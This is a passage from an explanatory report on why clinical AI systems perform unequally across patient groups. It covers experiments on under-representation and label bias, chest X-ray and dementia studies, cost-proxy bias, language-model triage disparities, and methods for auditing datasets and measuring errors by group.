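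How differently the model represented the groups helped predict which ones would be sensitive, while a group's size in the first stage and the model's initial accuracy for it did not. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers and bases its final decision on those numbers. If sick patients from two groups have similar numbers, and healthy patients do too, a decision rule learned from one group will work for the other. Alloula and colleagues prove that if only this final rule changes, changing the mix of patients can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy, where ε is the distance between the two groups' representations.

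Differences in imaging generally separated groups more than demographic differences did. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, whereas balancing it by X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points. However, the main experiments started from models already trained on data from every group. In models trained from scratch, a group's share of the data affected its loss up to ten times as strongly. The groups were also broad, and Alloula and colleagues note that finding no effect for white and non-white patients does not rule out an effect for a particular ethnic group.

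Intensive-care records also suggest that a group's share of the data is, on its own, a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for that group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined data from 12 American hospitals and found no significant relation between the change in an ethnic group's share and the change in the model's accuracy for it. Accuracy did depend on how far the model's predicted outcome rate for the group was from the true rate. Part of that link is arithmetic, since a model that predicts the wrong number of deaths must be wrong about some patients. But the link also fits the consent example, where the distorted outcome rate caused harm that changing group B's share could not fix.

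### An experiment that separates missing patients from wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data and that label bias is more harmful. They used seven datasets, one of them with two groupings. Five contain social or financial data, and two contain medical images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions.

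In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data at random. In another, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, which in the X-rays meant marking sick women as healthy. They left the test data unaltered and repeated each experiment ten times. Their main measure was the detection gap, which is the percentage of positive cases the model detected in the advantaged group minus the percentage it detected in the disadvantaged group.

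| Data and grouping | Unaltered data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local violent crime, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
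| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

The table gives the gap in percentage points. Removing the whole group significantly increased the gap in only two of the eight cases, income by sex and chest X-rays by sex, while changing all the positive labels did so in six.

But the right-hand column exaggerates the contrast. Changing every positive label trains the model to predict that nobody in the group is a positive case, whereas a model trained without the group can still apply what it learned from everyone else. A fairer comparison is between removing 20% of the group and changing 20% of its positive labels. Label bias still did more harm in that comparison, but by a much smaller margin. For chest X-rays, the gap was 4 points after removing patients and 9 after changing labels.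 For skin photographs, it was 11 and 16.

Label bias also did more harm where other features revealed which group a person belonged to. A model could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly (area under the curve 0.998), so it could learn to treat women's X-rays differently without explicit information about sex. In the employment data, where race was much harder to infer, even changing all the labels had little effect on the gap.

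Ceccon and colleagues also report that adding patients from a disadvantaged group to the training data can hurt that group. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of positive labels changed, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training entirely than when it was included. For skin photographs, leaving out patients with the darkest skin reduced the gap by 5 points, but the standard deviation was 8, so this is weak evidence. Ceccon and colleagues list chest X-rays as an exception in which including women still helped, but their separate figures suggest the opposite. The gap was 6 points with no women in the training data and 9 points with women included and 20% of their positive labels changed, so the reported benefit may be an error.

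*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) also found that more representative training data often produced less fair classifiers, and that over-sampling an under-represented group could increase bias against it. Recruiting more patients from a group may therefore not help that group, but these results do not show that missing patients are harmless in medicine. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion, and recommend reserving scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups for testing models.

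The two medical datasets support the main conclusion less well than the others. When the training data included no women, the X-ray model's detection rate for women fell from 44% to 39%, while the rate for men barely changed. For skin photographs, the gap in detection did not grow significantly. But when some patients with the darkest skin were missing from the training data, that group was at a significant disadvantage on another measure, which also counts healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags. These effects are modest and in the direction we would expect from the loss formula.

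None of the seven datasets consists of hospital records, which often have sparse histories and missing tests. Women made up 46% of the X-ray data, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small groups. An algorithm extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, so any errors in the labels would also appear in the supposedly unbiased test data. Most importantly, Ceccon and colleagues removed patients at random. When a hospital needs consent to include patients' data, the missing patients may be sicker, more frightened or less able to understand the consent form than those who remain, and these experiments did not test the effect of leaving them out.

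## Unequal performance measured in clinical systems

Ceccon and colleagues knew what had caused the performance gaps in their study because they had created them by removing patients or changing labels. Researchers who compare a model's errors between groups of patients usually find a gap first and then have to work out its cause. To show that missing patients are responsible, they would have to add such patients to the training data, or otherwise change the group's share of the data, and see whether the gap shrinks. Few studies do this. Most also test research models on past records or images, so the errors they count did not affect anyone's care.

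### Chest X-rays: similar ranking, unequal errors

The evidence is strongest for medical images, because large public datasets let researchers repeat the same test many times. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 133 models using 702,206 images. Of these, 117 are each designed to detect one of 13 findings in a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The others are designed to detect skin cancer or glaucoma. Two of the X-ray datasets, each from a single hospital, include patients' race.

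A model can perform worse for a group because it is bad at telling that group's sick patients from its healthy ones. Even a model that tells them apart equally well in every group can make unequal errors if it gives lower scores to one group's patients, sick and healthy alike. In this invented example, the model reports a finding whenever the score is at least 50.

| | Scores without the finding | Scores with the finding | False alarms | Findings detected |
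|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20, 30, 40, 55 | 45, 58, 65, 75 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Group B | 10, 20, 30, 45 | 35, 48, 55, 65 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Each group has 16 possible pairs of one patient with the finding and one without. The model ranks 15 of the 16 correctly in both groups, so the area under the curve is 0.94 for each. But every score in group B is 10 points lower, and the model misses half of that group's findings, compared with a quarter of group A's.

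Lotfinia and colleagues found this kind of pattern between racial groups. The area under the curve did not differ significantly by race for any of the 117 chest X-ray models at either hospital. The false alarm rate differed significantly for 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6. As with group B, the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings.

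Which group is worse off therefore depends on the consequences of the errors. Missing a collapsed lung is far more dangerous than a false alarm that makes a radiologist look again. Reducing one disparity can also widen another. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reported on a German pneumonia model whose developers reduced the disparities between men and women overall but widened the gap in detection.

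A model trained on too few patients from a group can be expected to rank that group's patients less well. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sign of this for race, but their test data included 10,972 White patients and only 2,082 Black, 1,407 Asian and 552 Hispanic patients. With so few patients in the smaller groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference in detecting a rare finding.

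The team also tested part of the explanation directly. Each of its models combines an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, with a simpler classifier, which turns those numbers into a score. The team trained 22 new encoders, some of them on a racially balanced set of X-rays. It left another encoder at its random starting values, so that one had learned nothing from patient data. The same pattern appeared in the 299 models built on these encoders, so the racial mix of the encoders' training data cannot be the main cause. But the classifier also learns from patient data, and balancing the encoder's training data does not test the effect of balancing the data used to train the classifier.

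Scores can shift for other reasons. A finding may be more common in one group, so the model learns to give that group higher scores for it. The labels may also be wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues counted an X-ray as negative if its labels did not mention the finding, so if radiologists reported minor findings less often for one group, some of that group's "false alarms" were correct.

Selective absence could have the same effect, as in the earlier example where sicker members of group B were less likely to consent. A shortage of patients is therefore unlikely to explain the racial gaps at these two hospitals, but the patients missing from the data may still differ from those in it.

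In the best-known study of the subject, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly classify patients as healthy if they were female, young, Black or Hispanic, or had Medicaid insurance. According to *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for checking clinical models for such gaps, this error rate was highest for patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even where the overall area under the curve was above 0.90. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, these patients would wait longest.

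The study established that the gaps existed but did not show that under-representation caused them. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap for women, who make up nearly half of the patients in the large public X-ray collections (48% of patients in the test data used by Lotfinia and colleagues).

Later researchers found other contributors to unequal performance. Lotfinia and colleagues describe a model by Glocker and colleagues that ranked patients about equally well in each racial group. Some differences in its errors between groups shrank once the test patients in each group had a similar mix of ages and diseases. Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Hospitals usually take X-rays from the front when a patient is too ill to stand, so the direction can affect a model's score for reasons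 unrelated to race.

Models can also use signs of a patient's group as a shortcut. A study in *Nature Medicine*, reported by the trade magazine Lab Manager, linked performance gaps between groups to models' ability to infer race, sex and age from an X-ray. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that label bias did more harm where a model could identify a person's group.

Grouping patients by race, sex and age may not identify those for whom a model works worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined the detection of enlarged hearts in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. When the researchers grouped patients by recorded information, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups. When an algorithm grouped the images by features a model had learned from them, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. Facts about the patients or how the images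 were taken could often explain the algorithm's groups.

Part of the wider range is expected, because an algorithm that draws its own group boundaries can separate difficult images from easy ones. Still, a model with an accuracy of 0.61 for some patients could pass a check that looked only at race and sex. These patients may have been rare in the training data, or their images may be harder to read, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

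### Women, darker skin and the Karlsruhe warning

In September 2026 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a German research university, warned in *AI in Medicine* (2026) that medical AI is accurate "but not for everyone". Hartmann (2026) interviewed two KIT researchers, Dana Mahr and Nora Weinberger, about the subject for *Präzise*, an article in the university's magazine.

Clinical trials excluded women for a long time because researchers treated the male body as the norm. Weinberger says an algorithm trained on the resulting data would recognise a heart attack with the symptoms typical of men but miss one that presents as nausea and exhaustion. Weinberger adds that studies severely under-represent the form of heart failure most common in women.

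Mahr and Weinberger describe their own research on digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients. A doctor could use one to test how a patient would respond to two treatments before prescribing either. Mahr and Weinberger reviewed 31 studies of digital twins and found that more than a third did not mention sex or gender. Only two had built gender into their design as both a social and a medical matter. Weinberger, Hery and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Beyond the gender data gap* that existing digital twins often leave out gender-sensitive and socioeconomic factors.

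The review shows that developers pay little attention to sex and gender, but it did not measure how accurate any digital twin was for women. Under-representation could plausibly make digital twins less accurate for women, but the review did not establish that they are. Women were historically under-represented in trials because researchers excluded them, not because they refused to take part. When Ceccon and colleagues left every woman out of an X-ray model's training data, the harm to women was real but smaller than the argument about heart attacks might suggest. Symptoms may differ more between the sexes than X-rays do, so the effect could be larger for a model that relies on symptoms.

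Weinberger also gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through a finger, whose readings are systematically too high for Black patients. A model that uses these readings will underestimate how ill Black patients are, no matter how many of them the dataset includes.

The link to under-representation is more direct for skin disease. heise online's *Hannover Messe* covered a project by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence that generates artificial images of skin conditions. The project exists because the images used to train diagnostic models include far fewer young people and people with darker skin, and the models recognise disease less reliably in these groups. Test data can also include few images of darker skin. In the two datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used to compare skin types, the two darkest of six types accounted for only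 689 of 5,000 test images.

The shortage and the poorer performance occur together, but that does not establish how much of the gap the shortage causes. Inflammation can look different on dark skin, and the doctors who label the images may be less practised at recognising it there. The removal experiments by Ceccon and colleagues are better evidence, because leaving out patients with the darkest skin put that group at a modest disadvantage. These experiments show that under-representation causes some harm for skin images, though apparently not most of the gap.

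### Poverty and incomplete records

Predictions can be less accurate for poorer patients even when a dataset includes them in roughly the right numbers. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, trained four types of model to predict whether a person would develop dementia in the following year. The models used age, sex and five years of diagnoses and procedures. The data came from two groups of residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota: 3,041 volunteers in a study of ageing and 19,572 people whose records were in a local medical database.

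The team measured performance by the balanced error rate, which averages the share of healthy people the model wrongly flags and the share of cases it misses. A model that flags 20% of healthy people and misses 40% of cases has a balanced error rate of 30%. In both groups of residents, the rate was generally higher for poorer people than for others.

The researchers identified poorer people in three ways. The HOUSES index uses four facts about a person's home. The Area Deprivation Index describes the neighbourhood, and the team ranked neighbourhoods against the rest of the state and against the whole country. These measures gave very different results for the volunteers in the ageing study:

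| Measure | Share classed as poorer | Expected number of poorer people with dementia in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| HOUSES index | 21% | 44 |
| Area index, state ranking | 25% | 61 |
| Area index, national ranking | 4% | 10 or 11 |

The last column is calculated from the 30% of volunteers that the team set aside for testing. Because the team also separated men from women, the national ranking left only about five poorer men and about five poorer women with dementia in the test set. One more missed case in a group of five raises the balanced error rate by 10 percentage points.

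The statistical tests may not account for this. Liu, Garg and colleagues compared groups using t-tests, but each model has only one error rate per group, so the tests presumably used the 1,000 resampled versions of each rate that the team had calculated. With that many values, even a trivial difference will usually count as significant. The gap usually pointed the same way in both groups of residents, which is more persuasive than the test results.

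Missed dementia diagnoses among poorer people are unlikely to fully explain the gap, because it appeared in both the medical database and the ageing study. In the database, a person was labelled as having dementia if a doctor had recorded a diagnosis, so missed diagnoses could have distorted the labels. In the ageing study, a committee diagnosed dementia after detailed assessments that did not depend on the person's usual care. Poorer participants may still have had less complete records of other illnesses, and the models relied on those records.

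To test whether the poorer group's share of the training data mattered, Liu, Garg and colleagues added artificial patients, created by blending similar real ones, until poorer and better-off people were equally represented. The gap between the groups tended to shrink on the measure of poverty they had balanced, but sometimes grew on another measure. Overall accuracy usually fell slightly, except when they balanced the ageing study's data by the HOUSES index. In that case, three of the four models improved for both groups.

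The results suggest that the poorer group's small share contributed to the gap without explaining all of it. But artificial patients give a group more weight in training without adding real information about it, so the experiment can't show what recruiting more poor patients would have achieved. Almost all the participants were white, so the experiment also provides little evidence about race.

An earlier study of children with asthma had found a similar gap using the HOUSES index. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, Juhn and colleagues (2022) found that the balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the poorest quarter as for other children. Relevant information was missing from the records of 41% of the poorest children and 24% of the others.

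Incomplete records are a likely cause, but the poorer children's asthma may also have been harder to predict, for instance because of damp housing or smoke at home. The figures show that incomplete records and worse predictions occurred together. To find out how much the missing information contributed, researchers would have to fill it in and test the model again, much as the access-to-care study did when it added patients' own accounts. The children were in the dataset, so this is not a case of under-representation.

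Researchers can also test the effect of a group's share of a dataset by varying that share. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes such an experiment with 303 patients and models for three conditions. The models worked about equally well for poorer and better-off patients with asthma and allergic rhinitis, but were more accurate for better-off patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

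The researchers then varied the poorer patients' share of the training data from 50% to 12.5%, keeping the total at 140 patients and repeating each version 1,000 times with different patients. Fixing the total is a good way to separate the effect of a group's share from that of dataset size. But the test set had only 58 people, 29 from each group, so one extra mistake changed a group's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Repeating the training did not enlarge the test set, so the experiment cannot settle whether moderate under-representation matters.

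Clinical systems often, but not always, perform worse for disadvantaged groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reviews studies of models that use medical records to identify patients with social problems such as insecure housing. One study found that such models worked poorly for non-white and Hispanic patients, although the best model used 78 pieces of information. Another found no meaningful difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. Few of the reviewed studies reported such comparisons, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

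### When the model predicts cost instead of need

Many American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. In an influential 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who had the same risk score from the software, even though the data included Black patients.

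The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users used the prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. But *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* explains that the American health system spends less on Black patients, who are also less likely to seek and obtain care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first patient's care will cost $10,000 next year and the second's will cost $7,000 because the second finds it harder to see a specialist. If the programme accepts patients with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit only the first patient, even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly.

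Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Under-representation did not cause this gap. The algorithm predicted costs, and because less money is spent on Black patients, adding more of them to the data would only have made its predictions of their lower costs more precise. A developer who checked how well the software predicted costs would have found little wrong, and *KAISEN* notes that the algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal the problem.

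A formula can also harm patients because of a rule people put into it. Liu, Garg and colleagues cite a method for estimating kidney function that used race and gave higher estimates for Black patients than for white patients. Black patients therefore appeared to have healthier kidneys, and doctors referred them later for transplants. Unlike most studies of AI, this example connects a biased calculation to a delay in care. But the cause was the explicit use of race, so a more representative dataset would not have helped while the formula still included it.

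### Language models and the way patients present themselves

Hospitals are also beginning to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer patients' messages and suggest what care they need. These models are trained mostly on huge collections of text, so a patient's refusal to share a hospital record has little effect on them unless the hospital trains them further on its own records. The way the patient writes can affect the model's answers much more.

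In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed details in patients' messages that should not affect treatment. For example, they added uncertain or dramatic wording, typing errors or extra spaces, or altered the patient's gender. They then compared the models' recommendations for the original and altered messages. The changes made the recommendations less consistent and less accurate, in ways that reduced the care patients would receive. The recommendations also differed between men and women, including when the researchers grouped patients by the gender the model had inferred from the text.

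The patients most affected could well be those whom consent procedures exclude. A patient with limited German or English is more likely to make writing mistakes, and a frightened patient may hedge ("I'm not sure, but it might be my chest"). Such hedging expresses uncertainty about symptoms, though, rather than doubt about sharing data. The experiment shows that a model can treat patients differently because of how they write, even if every patient has consented to the use of their records.

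Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared once without any social description and 31 times with a label such as a race, an income level or homelessness, while the medical details stayed the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. According to Digital Journal's *Is AI in medicine playing fair?*, the models occasionally changed their decisions because of a patient's social and economic profile.

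The models recommended less care for some groups and more for others. They were more likely to recommend CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. An unnecessary psychiatric referral can harm a patient by delaying treatment for a physical illness.

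Because the medical facts stayed the same, these experiments give stronger evidence of unequal treatment than comparisons between groups of real patients, where one group may be sicker. However, they do not show how the models acquired the bias. The training data may have contained too little about homeless patients, or a lot of text in which doctors described them with suspicion. Neither experiment tested whether under-representation was a cause.

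### From a refusal to a worse outcome

Neither these studies of performance nor the studies of consent follow patients from a refusal to share their data through to their clinical outcomes. The consent studies compare people who agreed with people who did not, but do not train a model on the resulting data, while the performance studies compare groups within a dataset, which cannot include people who refused under an opt-in rule.

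The groups compared in bias studies also often differ from those missing from health datasets. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, point out that most studies of bias in medical images look at sex or race and sometimes at age, while other characteristics receive much less attention. A review of language models in medicine, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, likewise focused on gender, race, ethnicity and age. Comparing age groups is useful because people over 80 are often missing from data collected with consent. But the data from the German emergency departments left out many patients because of language barriers or confusion, and comparing men with women, or Black with white patients, would not show whether a model fails these patients.

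Researchers could test whether excluding patients who do not consent makes a model less accurate for them. They could do this where an ethics board has waived consent for one study while patients decide about another, as happened at the veterans' hospital in Durham. They could train one model only on patients who signed and another on an equally large random sample of all patients, then compare the models' errors for patients who had not signed. If the first model made more errors, the exclusion would be the likely cause, because both models were trained on the same number of people. To show harm, a hospital would then have to use such a model in care and record whether patients were treated later than they should have been.

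## Finding out who is missing and who is served worse

A hospital that is deciding whether to use a decision-support system usually cannot run that experiment, because it rarely has access to the records of people who refused. It can still audit the system and the data behind it. An audit has five steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. Define the patients on whom staff will use the system.
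2. Compare them with the people in the training and test data.
3. Count how many patients from each group drop out at every stage of building the dataset.
4. Measure the system's errors separately for each group.
5. Repeat the measurements once the system is in use.

### Defining the patients and comparing them with the data

The definition of the target population needs to be specific. "Adult inpatients" is too vague if the system will also score people who arrive at night, speak no German or have dementia. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets*, which covers pathology, explains that detecting bias in a whole test dataset requires a good estimate of the target population's makeup. A hospital's admission statistics can supply ages and sexes, but other facts may be missing, as birthplace was for many patients in Nijmegen.

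A hospital that buys a system also needs the manufacturer's figures. HMP Global Learning Network reports that a research letter in *JAMA* on FDA-authorised AI devices for dementia found too little demographic information available to judge whether the training and test data were representative.

Buyers should also ask which patients the manufacturer's trials excluded, because a hospital would still use the device on them. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials and 42% of cardiovascular trials of FDA-cleared AI devices excluded pregnant patients, and trials often left out people who did not speak English.

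### Counting losses at each step

Reports of clinical trials usually include a flow diagram showing how many patients remained at each stage. A flow diagram for machine learning also shows the make-up of the group at each stage. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that draws such diagrams, and demonstrates it with an imaginary study of whether heart damage raises the risk of death from sepsis. The study uses real records from more than 200 American hospitals and requires a result from a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage.

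| Patients kept | Number | White | Hispanic | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intensive-care patients | 126,750 | 77.6% | 3.7% | 62.8 |
| No known heart disease | 117,489 | 78.0% | 3.7% | 62.5 |
| Sepsis | 17,161 | 78.0% | 3.9% | 64.6 |
| Troponin result available | 1,094 | 85.3% | 1.0% | 69.1 |

The last step kept 7.0% of the white patients and 1.7% of the Hispanic patients. A conventional table of the final 1,094 patients would not show this.

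The software summarises each change as a standardised mean difference. For age, it divides the change in the average (4.5 years) by the typical spread of ages (about 14.4 years), which gives 0.3. Ellen and colleagues suggest looking closely at anything above 0.1. The difference for race and ethnicity was only 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, although the share of Hispanic patients had fallen by about three-quarters. An auditor should therefore read the counts as well as the summary.

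The diagram also does not show what caused the losses. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of having a troponin test were about 8% lower than white patients'. That difference is far too small to explain the losses. Perhaps the hospitals whose troponin results reached the database treated few Hispanic patients.

Some exclusions do less damage. In a second example, Ellen and colleagues kept only each patient's first intensive-care stay, then dropped very short stays and stays without a kidney test. No tracked characteristic changed by more than 0.07.

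Both diagrams start with an existing database, so they cannot show who never entered it. Where data use depends on consent, the first box should contain everyone eligible to be asked for consent, and later boxes should contain those whom staff selected, assessed, reached and persuaded to sign, as in the study of German emergency departments.

Developers can also exclude patients through choices that don't look like exclusions. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, used the records of about 22 million Americans to build 64 versions of a dataset for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19. The versions differed in six choices, each with two reasonable options, such as whether a positive test could precede admission by seven days or ten. Whether to drop records without an exact admission time had a large and consistent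 effect on accuracy, and the effects of the choices differed by gender, race and ethnicity. An auditor could ask a developer to repeat the group comparisons with the most important of these choices reversed.

### Documenting a dataset's limits

Anyone who audits a dataset depends on what its creators documented. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international programme. Some are for people who compile health datasets and cover how to document who is in the data and what its limitations are. The rest are for people who use the data to build or test AI, and aim to help them find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

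More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients. The programme used the Delphi method, in which participants vote repeatedly and organisers revise the proposals between rounds in response to comments. In the online rounds, organisers dropped an item only if at least 75% of voters opposed it. The rule was stricter at a two-day meeting of 26 people, where each item needed 70% support.

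Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. They argue that every dataset has limitations, so users should treat missing information about limitations as a limitation too. They also note that curators sometimes remove patients whose gender does not fit one of two categories. The votes established what the participants agreed on, but they cannot show whether datasets documented in this way lead to fairer systems.

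### Measuring errors by group

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. If 50 patients in a group deteriorate and the system flags 40 of them, its sensitivity for that group is 80% and its false-negative rate is 20%.

Calibration by group compares predicted risks with actual outcomes in each group. If a system gives 200 patients in a group an average risk of 20%, about 40 of them should deteriorate. If 60 do, the system underestimates that group's risk. An auditor should also check patients at low, medium and high predicted risk separately, because an overestimate at one end can cancel out an underestimate at the other.

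These figures are unreliable when a group has few true cases. If *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of true cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| True cases in the group | Observed sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 62% to 98% |
| 100 | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| 500 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

With 20 cases, the system might be excellent for the group or miss more than a third of its sick patients. The formula is crude for such small numbers, but the better Wilson interval, 58% to 92%, is hardly more helpful. Even a group with many patients can have few cases. If a condition affects 2% of a group of 1,000 people, only 20 have it.

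Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Suppose a system detects 80% of 500 cases in one group and 65% of 20 cases in another. The gap is 15 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in the smaller group's favour to 36 points against it. A manufacturer could truthfully report finding no significant difference, but the hospital would learn almost nothing from this about whether the system serves the smaller group worse.

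### What published tests of commercial products report

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, June 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology AI products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age group, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) reported both patient numbers and the product's performance for any such group, and only eight did so for race and ethnicity.

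Studies did not become significantly more likely to report performance by group over time, and those that manufacturers paid for were no more or less likely to do so. AI studies outside radiology also often leave out demographic information. Of the 268 ophthalmology studies in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, 96 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share fell from 46% in 2020 to 35% in 2023, though not steadily.

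Of the 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detection, 14 probably had too few patients to compare the sexes. The 67% figure that Osaka Metropolitan University highlighted in its announcement refers only to these tests. Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points requires 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If one person in ten has the disease, a dataset needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By the same arithmetic, studying a group that makes up 5% of patients would require a dataset of roughly 28,000 people, unless researchers deliberately recruited more from that group.

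The team also worked out how poor a group's results could be without contradicting a good overall figure:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

One widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%, if it detected every case in men. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be as low as zero. These calculations assume that a group's share of patients with the disease is the same as its share of all patients, which may not be true. They give only the lowest sensitivity that is arithmetically possible and are not evidence that the product performs this badly.

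The study covers only published research. Regulators do not require manufacturers to publish the evidence they submit, so some may have tested how well their products work for different patient groups without reporting it in a journal.

Some information is missing because patients chose not to give it. Walston and colleagues respect that choice and recommend labelling these patients clearly as unknown, then running a second test on a benchmark dataset with known demographics. But the benchmark includes only people who disclosed their details, and those who decline may be the same people who hesitate to share their records. An audit should therefore also report errors for the "unknown" group.

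### Estimating errors for people outside the data

Tests by group still cover only people in the test data. Liu, Wang and Altman, whose simulations showed that adjusting for only some causes of selection can make a model look better than it is, also propose an upper limit on a model's average loss in the wider population. To calculate it, developers do not need the outcomes of anyone outside the dataset. They need:

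- a dataset that records every characteristic that affected who entered it, even if they do not know which ones those are;
- data on individuals in the wider population for at least one of those characteristics, such as income;
- the average and variance of the other candidate characteristics in that population.

The method also assumes that every kind of patient in the population had some chance of entering the dataset. It then multiplies the model's loss for each patient by two weights and takes the average:

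upper bound = average of (*w* × *φ* × loss)

Suppose people on low incomes make up 10% of the dataset and 20% of the population. Each of them then has a *w* of 2. The second weight, *φ*, allows for causes of selection that developers cannot observe directly in the population, such as employment. If 5% of low-income patients in the dataset are smokers with heart disease, but the rate is 10% among those who are also unemployed, *φ* is 2. The model's loss for a low-income smoker with heart disease is therefore multiplied by four. *φ* uses the highest rate in any such subgroup, so it is never below 1 and the estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

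In tests with simulated selection by Liu and colleagues, the bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of cases with data from All of Us and 90% of cases with artificial data, compared with 82% and 50% for the best simpler method. On average, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 in both settings, on a scale where a model that always predicts a 50% risk scores 0.69. The simpler methods were usually closer to the true loss but underestimated it more often. Because the bound tends to be too high, a hospital that relied on it would sometimes reject a model that would have worked acceptably.

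The team then used real rather than simulated selection, with emergency patients at one American hospital as the dataset and All of Us participants as the population. The estimates for high blood pressure and diabetes came close to the true loss, but the true loss for deaths in hospital was unknown. As in the simulations, the people standing in for the population were volunteers.

One simulation resembled the problem of consent because it favoured people with higher incomes and more confidence in the medical system. The bound held for a model that predicted coronary heart disease. This was possible because All of Us had data on participants' confidence. If a hospital's dataset lacks this information, the method cannot identify distrust as a cause of selection, and the bound may be too low. Liu and colleagues' checks on their assumptions also rely on recorded characteristics.

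The bound applies to the average over the whole population, so a model could fail badly for 2% of patients and barely raise that average. Liu and colleagues leave separate bounds for each group to future work.

### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

A model can also learn to rely on a feature that happens to accompany a disease in the training data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images, which often include a ruler if they come from a cancer clinic but not if they come from a general clinic. A model trained on both could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

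ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July that Johns Hopkins University and the FDA had developed G-AUDIT, a method for finding such shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the underlying paper, describes the method. Three of its authors work at the FDA.

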